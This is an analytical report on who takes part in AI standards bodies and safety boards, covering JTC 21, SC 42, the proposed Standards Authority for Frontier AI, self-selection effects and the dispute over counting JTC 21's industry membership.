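SC 42 is the international committee for AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC. Experts join it in much the same way as JTC 21, but its member countries have equal votes, so Luxembourg's counts as much as that of the United States. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC can adopt SC 42's standards as European ones, so a position defeated in one committee may still be adopted through the other.

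In the United States, experts reach SC 42 through INCITS, an information technology standards committee accredited by ANSI, the national body. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help develop a framework through INCITS for managing frontier AI risks, such as the creation of cybersecurity or biological threats. The invitation is broad, but INCITS charges membership fees.

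#### Joining as an individual or a company

IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, has no national delegations. People join many of its projects as individuals, while companies and universities join others as organisations with one vote each. At least 75% of the ballot group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The French engineer could vote on an IEEE standard herself, which she can't do at JTC 21. But an IEEE standard doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so it has less legal weight.

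MLCommons is a consortium that writes benchmarks, including AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Companies pay dues, and academics can join on easier terms. A benchmark can function like a standard if customers start asking for a good score.

The Frontier Model Forum is much harder to join. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work together on safety, and it admits only companies that develop frontier models, so the engineer's non-profit would not qualify. At its launch, the Forum promised in *Our purpose* to create an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy and priorities. Such a board can bring in outside opinions, but the companies are free to reject its advice.

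#### Consortia that governments convene

A government can also assemble a group itself. In February 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups to help its new AI Safety Institute develop guidance. Applicants sent a letter describing what they could contribute and, if NIST accepted them, signed a cooperative research agreement. Members could supply expertise and comment on plans, but NIST decided what to publish.

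In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and narrowed its focus to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI tests frontier models under separate agreements with the companies that build them. The consortium's role has been less clear since the change, and it is probably no longer the obvious place to start for someone who wants to influence CAISI.

Britain has tried something similar for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems can be trusted. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government set up the consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. The European Commission took a different approach to its Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, appointing independent experts to chair the drafting.

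Government institutes can also take part in standards work run by other organizations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well suited to this because they have technical staff and a government mandate to work with other countries. The paper compares three possible groups of countries: signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety; the United States and China, perhaps with other signatories; and all countries. The Seoul signatories would probably agree more quickly than the whole world, but many users of frontier models live in countries that didn't sign.

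### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to add a standards body of their own. The idea became prominent on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for one led by the US. He has since stepped down from running Google's AI work and become DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

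#### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested a new body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator. The body would choose benchmarks, and any company whose model passed certain thresholds on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first these companies would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the risks became serious enough.

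Hassabis wanted a board that "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". He didn't specify how many seats these members would have, who would choose them or who else would be on the board. FINRA reserves board seats for people from outside its industry, but Hassabis made no such provision for consumers, workers or foreign governments. He wrote that the larger economic and philosophical questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But his proposed body would deal with one of those questions, since deciding when to slow development means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

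Most of the money would probably come from the industry, because testing large models needs expensive computers and well-paid staff. Companies would then be funding tests of their own products, though a levy they couldn't withdraw would be less worrying than a donation. Hassabis seems to have seen part of the problem. The companies would help develop the first tests, but he wanted the body to gain enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

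Hassabis consulted widely before publishing his plan, but mostly with other AI industry leaders. He told the Los Angeles Times (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he had discussed it with virtually every major AI lab and with chief executives including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good basis for discussion. Fortune (2026) lists further support from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. These endorsements are good evidence that companies would join, but little evidence that anyone else would trust the result. Austin argues that any governance structure for AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and endorsements from industry leaders don't establish any of these.

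#### How the government dropped out

Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The government initially seemed willing to help. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that Bloomberg reported three days after his essay that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

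The plan then stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li (李) adds in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

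This made the proposed body less like FINRA, although the comparison continued. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, but nobody outside the industry could require the new body to change its board or rules.

#### What is public and what is only reported

OpenAI has publicly confirmed the joint project. Altman has also said that the leading labs must set up a standards body even if the US government doesn't support it, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The article cites media reports that a working group had been meeting since July.

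Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September. Other outlets repeated them, but that isn't independent confirmation, and Stan says her publication had not verified the report. The name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), is also tentative.

The accounts differ on who might run the proposed body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, to be chief executive, and also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Li mentions both as under discussion for the top posts, along with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg. But the working group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and some may no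 longer be under consideration. All four have political or business connections, and none is mainly an AI safety researcher.

The researchers are on a separate list of possible scientific advisers. Li names Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano already sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, so a third role would make his conflicts of interest harder to manage. SAFA may certify outside auditors, and OpenAI has hired METR as one. If Barnes kept her job at METR, she could be advising on the rules that determine whether it qualified. The companies may still be right to want them both, because few people know as much about testing frontier models. But as advisers they would have less authority than the chief executive, and possibly no vote.

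SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing, but a second tester could duplicate its work. SAFA may also overlap with other private bodies. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI backs the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use.

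#### Meta and the companies outside

Li reports that the working group had not settled SAFA's membership rules. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, in the first round of assessments. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so these developers could later come under rules they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry fear that this would keep competitors out. Hassabis's seats for open-source representatives would only partly address that fear, because a few representatives would have a voice but could still lose every vote.

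Zuckerberg objects more broadly to industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports, and Meta thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. He has a commercial reason to resist rules that three of his rivals are writing, but his objection could still be right, because those rivals have a commercial reason to write rules that suit them. A weakness of his alternative is that each company would decide whether its own safeguards are good enough.

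Meta has cooperated with some efforts, joining the Frontier Model Forum in 2024 and signing the White House Accord in September 2026. The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). Meta may prefer a voluntary meeting that includes it from the start over a permanent body that others have designed.

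By early December 2026 the companies did not appear to have published a charter for SAFA, a list of its board seats or a budget. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the Accord's signatories agreed to each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. SAFA might not exist by then. If it later certifies auditors, the first ones it considers may already have contracts with the companies that founded it.

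## How self-selection skews membership

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will decide whom SAFA admits, whereas JTC 21 takes almost any expert a national body will nominate. Industry still supplies most of JTC 21's participants, mainly because of self-selection. People and organisations decide for themselves whether to take part, and a cloud company is more likely to do so than a tenants' association.

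### The decision to take part

An organisation has reason to join a committee when its stake in the outcome, multiplied by the influence it expects to have, exceeds the cost of taking part:

*stake × expected influence > cost*

The stake is how much better off the organisation would be with the text it wants than with the likely alternative. Expected influence is how much joining raises the chance of getting that text. This increase can be tiny even when the chance is high. For example, a consumer group gains nothing by attending if its preferred clause would pass anyway. The cost covers fees, travel and staff time.

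In a hypothetical example, a strict standard for hiring software would cost one developer €2 million. Sending an engineer to the committee costs the developer €100,000 and raises the chance of a milder standard by ten percentage points, for an expected saving of €200,000. The strict standard would also save a million job applicants €10 each by catching unfair rejections. Together the applicants have €10 million at stake, five times as much as the developer, but a single applicant with the same influence would spend €100,000 for an expected gain of €1.

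The applicants could hire their own engineer for ten cents each. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they usually don't. All of them get the better standard whether or not they pay, so each does best by letting the others pay, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody hires the engineer. A small group can avoid this problem because one member may have enough at stake to pay for everybody. Olson noticed that the largest member then tends to pay more than its share, which is why a start-up can benefit from a lenient clause that a much bigger rival negotiated.

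Olson argued that large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something outsiders can't have, which he called a selective incentive. Workers may join a union for legal help, and the union can then spend some of their dues on standards work. This helps explain why unions and consumer federations, which already existed for other purposes, sit on JTC 21. People rejected by hiring software, by contrast, have little reason to found an association.

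Companies and consultants get selective incentives too, and Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, found many of them on JTC 21. She attended meetings of one of its working groups from June 2023 and drew on interviews with 16 of the committee's experts, which first appeared in Gornet and Herman's *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024). Interviewees described finding business partners, winning consultancy work and steering a standard towards a product they already planned to sell. One, who ran a small company, said that bigger firms treated it differently once they saw it was helping to write their rules. Committee work can therefore be worthwhile for a small organisation, especially one with something to sell.

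### How the skew compounds

Seemingly modest differences in joining rates can reverse the balance of a committee. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 firms and 900 affected groups are eligible, and the committee turns no group away. If 40% of the firms and 3% of the groups join, the committee has 40 firms and 27 groups. Firms are then about 60% of the members, though only 10% of the eligible organisations.

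After joining, members still have to attend and then draft text, and a few go on to chair or edit. Suppose that 90% of the member firms attend regularly, half of those draft text, and half of the firms that draft take a leading post. Among the member groups, suppose that only a third go on at each of these three steps.

| Stage | Firms | Groups | Firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 100 | 900 | 10% |
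| Join | 40 | 27 | 60% |
| Attend regularly | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Draft text | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Chair or edit | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The losses at each stage multiply, so although groups outnumber firms nine to one among the eligible, firms hold nine-tenths of the leading posts. This limits what a recruitment drive can achieve. If three times as many groups joined and the later losses stayed the same, firms would fall to 33% of the members but still hold nine of the twelve leading posts. Anyone reading the membership list would think the problem had been solved.

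Nobody has published figures this precise for a real committee, but many of the experts who register for JTC 21 seem to take no active part. One of Gornet's interviewees, an overworked participant, guessed that about fifteen people were active across all the working groups, although 218 had registered for just one of them. Other interviewees agreed that many registered experts only watch, often to tell their employers what is coming.

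Deadlines can narrow the group further. CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for "already-active experts" for the small group that was to finish six delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to save time, since newcomers would have needed months to catch up, but it gave the most say over the text to people who had been able to afford to take part earlier.

### What it costs to take part

Time is probably the largest barrier to taking part. Philippe Saint-Aubin, a trade unionist on JTC 21, estimated in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that each standard takes two to ten hours a month. That study is now dated, because its seven named interviewees spoke in spring 2022, when the committee had barely started. Its other source was a workshop of 25 people. Gornet's later interviews suggest a heavier load. One expert spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Another, who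 tried to follow both JTC 21 and SC 42, had up to 11 hours of meetings a week and sometimes attended two at once on two computers.

The work sped up again in the winter of 2025–26. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 circulated a revised draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in December and accepted requests to reconsider it until 4 January. The draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London, with online attendance possible, for disputes about the proposed answers. A large company can assign an employee to this work over the holidays, but an academic has to fit it around teaching and gets no publications from it. Standards don't name their authors, and some academics told Gornet that they were putting their careers at risk.

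Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer organisation, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some national consumer groups had missed so many meetings that they lost good standing under their standards bodies' rules, and the bodies then disregarded their contributions. Even people who attend need a long time to become effective. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) quotes one expert's estimate that it takes more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process.

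Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, both at Oxford, interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on rival documents, and chose them to be as varied as possible. Interviewees named three groups that struggle to find the time and money to take part: civil society organisations, small and medium-sized firms, and participants from poorer countries. One contrasted experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, funded by large technology companies, with civil society experts who can barely manage five. That comparison is one person's description of the extremes. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it can help identify obstacles but can't establish how common each one is.

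Money matters most to people whose employers don't regard standards work as part of the job. Some plenary meetings are in person, and Gornet found that researchers at public universities often had to apply for a grant each time they travelled. Some experts entitled to an exemption from membership fees had trouble getting it. ANEC recruited its first expert for JTC 21 with outside support, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*. *Generative AI and international standardization* adds that full-time standards experts know the procedures better, which helps them advance their employers' aims.

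Drafts are also confidential, so an organisation outside the committee can't easily judge how much it has at stake before paying to see them. Those who join face hundreds of poorly sorted documents and many acronyms. An expert working alone has little help with these, but Gornet found that large companies tend to send teams, so one colleague can follow the risk management draft while another follows cybersecurity. Some of the Oxford interviewees also described companies placing employees on several countries' national committees, which gives one company a voice in several votes.

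Participants can also expect little influence. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote, and Giovannini recalled that six years of work on another standard changed one line. David Filip of Huawei, who also works on JTC 21, said that even industry experts are lucky if one to three of their lines survive. Three lines may still justify a salary for a company with millions at stake, but a union whose members also have disputes over pay and safety can reasonably choose to stay away.

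The same reasoning leads some powerful companies not to take part. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the traditional standards bodies. These developers can sell a chatbot without an international standard, whereas makers of network equipment need one for their products to work together. AI developers can also use the Frontier Model Forum and other faster venues. Membership therefore skews towards firms with standards departments, such as established technology companies, and describing the bodies as dominated by industry can obscure the absence of the companies whose models cause the most concern.

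Critics of JTC 21 have drawn harsher conclusions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people in the field, describes independent experts as outnumbered and underfunded. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is likely to look for such problems, but its account of resources agrees with the academic studies. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argue that well-resourced firms can shape the standards to suit their commercial interests, according to University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* (2025). Their argument is about what the process allows and isn't evidence of how often firms succeed.

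Most of the people interviewed for these studies had managed to join a committee or board, so the studies have a selection problem of their own. People who attended once, understood nothing and never came back are hard to find. The Ada Lovelace Institute tried to reach outsiders through its workshop and polled civil society organisations that weren't on JTC 21, none of which was certain it could spare the time. But fewer than half of the participants answered the polls, and those who came already had some interest in technology policy, so the results may understate how remote standards work seems to everyone else.

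### Why company boards differ

People can join a company's safety review board only by invitation, so membership depends on whom the company or the sitting members think to invite and on who declines. Fees and travel costs hardly matter at this stage, since the company can pay for both.

OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their fellow directors, and Anthropic's trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. This tends to keep membership within the same network, even when everyone wants the best person. Members of a board that reads confidential test results need to trust one another, and people find it easiest to trust those they have worked with or whom a friend recommends. Colleagues and friends often share assumptions.

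Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of qualified experts think a company should slow down, but only 10% of the sitting board members' acquaintances do. If the board fills five vacancies at random from among qualified experts, there is a 17% chance that none of the five will hold that view. If it fills them at random from its members' acquaintances, the chance is 59%. The example leaves out an opposing effect, which is that a dissenter who does get in brings a different set of acquaintances. Paul Christiano's appointment at OpenAI may also matter for this reason.

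Self-selection also affects standards bodies. JTC 21 is formally open, but Gornet found that experts often heard about it from someone already inside, and one expert reported bringing in about fifteen people. Another said that recruits who shared the group's outlook gave it more weight in negotiations. Civil society experts can recruit allies in the same way, but a large company has more people to call on.

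A staff safety group draws its members from people who chose to work at the company and have stayed. Someone who believes that nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to apply, and employees who become deeply unhappy with the company's approach can leave, as Jan Leike did in 2024. Those who remain may still disagree with management on a great deal, but probably not on whether to build the models at all.

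#### Who says no

Refusals can push a board in either direction. A harsh critic may decline because a seat would lend the company her reputation and confidentiality would stop her from saying in public what she knows. If she expects to lose every argument that matters, she would be accepting that silence in return for almost no influence. Some critics do join, however. Christiano did so while saying publicly that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

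Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may also refuse a seat, because the work looks like a lot of reading about something that won't happen and they have other things to do. Safety work therefore tends to attract people who are already worried. When critics refuse to join and sceptics don't bother, the board is missing both ends of the range of opinion.

Seven candidates for a board might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%. The middle estimate is 5%. If the two most worried refuse to join, it falls to 2%, and if the two least worried refuse, it rises to 10%. If all four refuse, it is still 5%, so the board looks balanced, but nobody is left to argue for stopping a project or for dropping a pointless test.

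Outsiders see only the people who accepted. If a board has no critics, the company may have invited none, or it may have invited six who all declined, and these problems need different remedies. A company could publish how many people it approached and how many refused without naming anyone. This would take little effort and would show whether the problem is who gets invited or the terms of the job.

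### When self-selection does no harm

A lopsided membership doesn't always produce lopsided opinions. Self-selection is harmless to the balance of views when willingness to join is unrelated to the views that bear on the decision. Statisticians who study surveys with many non-respondents have a formula for the error:

*members' average view − eligible population's average view = covariance of joining and view ÷ average chance of joining*

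The covariance measures whether people with a particular view are more likely to join. If it is zero, the members' average view should match the population's, apart from chance, no matter how few people join.

If 80% of firms but only 30% of groups want developers to set their own risk thresholds, about 60% of the members in the earlier example of a committee of 40 firms and 27 groups would favour the idea, compared with only 35% of eligible organisations. The surplus of firms would make no difference if firms and groups favoured it equally. For the committee to reflect the views of all eligible organisations, the members in each category would also have to resemble those that stayed away. Groups that can afford a standards expert may be larger and more comfortable with industry than those that can't.

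In a letter defending the system, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplies most participants and called this "a functional feature of standards". That is a fair answer for some of JTC 21's work, such as its document on how AI systems should log events. A bank and a consumer group may disagree about what to record, but they will rarely disagree about the format of a timestamp, and the people who build logging software know most about that. Another document, on risk management, describes how to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's defence is much weaker there, because the seller of a system and the people it might harm have different interests in the decision.

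For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. It found the experts through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. A board of experts would probably start out much more hopeful about AI than the people its decisions affect.

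The two groups had similar views on regulation. Among the public, 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 56% of the experts. An all-expert committee might therefore represent the public fairly well on whether to have rules, but badly on how much benefit to expect in return for a risk.

Differences among experts matter more for standards bodies, where nearly everyone is an expert of some kind. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company experts are also the ones whose employers pay them to attend, so willingness to join is almost certainly related to opinion on questions such as whether developers may test their own models. Pew didn't survey committee members, and opinions may have shifted since 2024, so the size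 of the gap on any committee is unknown.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. A company that recruits reviewers who know the safety literature will therefore tend to get a board more worried than the field as a whole. If reading the literature makes people worry, that board is better informed than the average researcher. If worried people are just more likely to read it, the board is skewed like a committee full of company engineers, but in the opposite direction. A survey taken at a single point in time can't establish which explanation is right.

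## How membership is counted, and why the counts disagree

Two public claims about JTC 21's membership contradict each other. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that companies and consultancies supplied 55% of the members it had identified. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check either claim because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members and their employers.

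### The count from LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer. Its researchers then searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", since many experts mention the committee on their profiles. They added people whom others had called members in posts, and found a few more through conference biographies, for a total of 143 names.

| Category | People | Share of the 143 |
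|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, not broken down | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together had 78 people, which gives the 55% figure. The remaining 29 may include civil servants and staff of national standards bodies, but the group's article doesn't break them down.

The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 people. The share working for companies or consultancies would then be 39% if none of the 57 did, and 68% if all of them did. The LinkedIn count therefore can't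 establish by itself that industry had a majority.

Some kinds of member seem more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think so. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, while a civil servant gains little from it. If this affects who mentions the committee, the list probably has too many consultants. It could also have too few company employees, if some employers prefer them to keep quiet.

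Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish the membership of their AI committees, which decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half of the members in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society supplied 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 Dutch members, and the electronics company Philips had more branches on the committee than civil society had organisations. These figures don't depend on who uses LinkedIn, but they cover only three of the 34 countries, and committees that publish their membership may differ from those that don't.

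### The committee's own questionnaire

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness tried to count the committee's members by surveying them. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the group's co-chairs were Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC, which represents trade unions, and Cezara Popovici of ANEC, which represents consumers. The group sent committee members and experts a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 and closed it on 31 March. It asked for much more than LinkedIn profiles reveal, covering their country, gender and the interest they represented, as well as their experience of standards work, the time they spent on it and how well they knew the AI Act.

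The public has seen almost none of the answers. In June ETUC expected to include the final results in a later newsletter. In September it reported that the committee had circulated them internally in August, and it promised a synthesis in the next issue, but the November issue didn't contain one. The task group then presented its findings to the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen. ETUC's December account of the presentation listed the questionnaire's topics but gave no figures.

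The most informative public result is the Commission's one-sentence statement, in its letter to the Ombudsman, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half. The Commission added that the results were on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which outsiders can't access. It didn't say how many replies there were, give a figure for any single category or define "independent".

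The number of replies matters because people choose whether to answer a questionnaire. A committee might have 110 members from companies and consultancies and 90 others. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second reply, the task group receives 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else. The others then make up 55% of the replies but only 45% of the members. People who worry about inclusiveness may well be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, but without the response rates, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

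### Where consultants belong

The two counts may also differ because they treat consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with the companies. A self-employed consultant asked which interest she represents might reasonably say she is independent, and the task group may have accepted that answer.

Counting the 24 consultants as independents would cut industry's share of the 143 identified members from 55% to 38%. The consultants, academics and civil society members together come to 60 people, or 42%, which is 12 short of a majority. Those 12 could come from the 29 people whom the campaign group didn't break down, if enough of them were officials or other independents. Reclassifying the consultants could therefore turn an industry majority into an independent one. This is only a possible explanation, because the task group hasn't published how it classified the answers.

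Neither classification is right for every consultant. Some of the campaign group's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them on national committees in countries where they have no office. But other consultants might draft comments for a consumer association or help small hospitals comply with the law. It would be more sensible to classify consultants by their clients, but they don't have to disclose them.

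Small firms are also hard to classify. In its December newsletter, ETUC included Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, among the civil society organisations at the Copenhagen meeting. That makes sense if the aim is to separate groups with little money from large corporations. It makes less sense when the issue is how much testing a developer must do, since a small developer might want less testing for the same reason as a big one.

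A count by delegation has the opposite problem of hiding civil society. People from SaferAI, a French non-profit, belonged to national delegations at the same meeting. Such a count would have listed SaferAI's engineers under a country, along with the employees of Microsoft and Philips.

The European Commission has supported both sides of the dispute. In a January 2025 letter, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority" but noted that it had no official figures. Thirteen months later, it reported that the other categories made up more than half of the membership. The questionnaire may have corrected a mistaken impression, the membership may have changed, or officials may have used "industry" more broadly in the letter than the task group did in its questionnaire.

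### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 12 May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for documents showing whom JTC 21's experts worked for, and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which writes the risk management standard. It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission replied on 28 August that its digital department didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

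The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, she asked how many members represented industry, consultancies, other private entities, public authorities, civil society and academic institutions. Because she listed consultancies separately, a full answer would have settled much of the disagreement between the two counts. She also asked to inspect a list of the members' names and affiliations.

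The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it held no official statistics of this kind. It said the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so a Google employee nominated by the Irish body appears as Irish. It then cited the questionnaire, but the figure it gave, "more than half", did not count consultancies separately. A year earlier, the Commission had written that the members' list includes contact details. Work email addresses would reveal many employers, but not a consultant's clients.

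The Commission also gave reasons for keeping the records secret. JTC 21's experts agree to a code of conduct that bars them from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this interest doesn't extend to agendas, minutes and experts' contributions, since a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. It also said that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

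In a letter dated 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work. But she wrote that important issues remained, particularly on transparency, and noted that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest could also require access to minutes or the list of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman's public page for the case listed no outcome.

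### What a headcount leaves out

A complete list of members and their employers would still give only a rough idea of who influences the standards, because an expert who registered in 2022 and never came back would count the same as one who wrote half a draft.

Attendance is a better guide, and JTC 21 already records it. ETUC counted over 160 participants at the Stavanger plenary in May 2025 and about 200 people, from 22 European countries, registered for Copenhagen that November. Since 34 national bodies belong to the committee, about a dozen apparently had nobody there, even though people could attend some of these meetings online. When ETUC (2025) announced the questionnaire, it said the task group would compare the answers with attendance records. If the task group publishes the comparison, outsiders could see whether civil society makes up a smaller share of attendees than of the list.

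Far fewer people write standards than attend committee meetings. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write standards. A group that can send only one person may have no part in the drafting even if it attends every plenary. According to ETUC's slides in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), from a training event for committee officers, the confederation has about 14 to 17 active experts across all its technical committees, on subjects from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. Only national bodies vote, so ETUC would need an ally on each of the 34 national committees to influence every vote on an AI standard.

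#### Who holds the posts

The evidence on leading posts is more mixed than the headcounts. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, which also handles the standards on quality management and conformity assessment. The European Commission reports that ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS, which represents environmental groups, seems to monitor the work without participating actively. A count of organisations would give ANEC and ECOS equal weight.

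Large companies also hold important posts. In January 2025 Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, was the editor for quality management at JTC 21. She had previously edited the related international standard at SC 42. Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, but can choose when to ask an awkward question or how firmly to support a proposal.

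Leadership posts also matter at SC 42, which appears to have no published count of its experts by country or gender. ISO's list of the committee's member countries doesn't show how many experts each one sends. In early 2025 the committee's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and its working group convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. For the membership of ISO committees in general, the campaign group had to use a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. That study is much too old to be useful for AI. The newsletter that follows SC 42 for civil society isn't a substitute either, since ETUC acknowledged that none of the newsletter's contributors could attend the October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person.

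#### Employers, past and present

People on separate delegations may work for the same company. One expert told the campaign group that members from seven countries had once raised their hands and made very similar points, and that all seven turned out to have the same line manager. This would look like broad agreement across Europe in a count by country but like one company's opinion in a count by employer, although the seven colleagues may sincerely have agreed.

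Past jobs make members even harder to classify. Among the 143 names, Corporate Europe Observatory found at least 13 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Google and Huawei, and 11 former employees, six of whom had spent many years at IBM. Including the former employees raises the four companies' share from 9% to as much as 17%, or slightly less if anyone worked for two of them. A former employee may still share the company's outlook and have friends there, or may have left over a disagreement, so counting these people as company representatives would be a mistake. But listing someone who retired from IBM last year only as an academic or an independent would leave out useful information.

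### Comparing members with a population

A group's share of the seats means little until one knows its share of the reference population. The representation ratio compares them:

*representation ratio = group's share of members ÷ group's share of the reference population*

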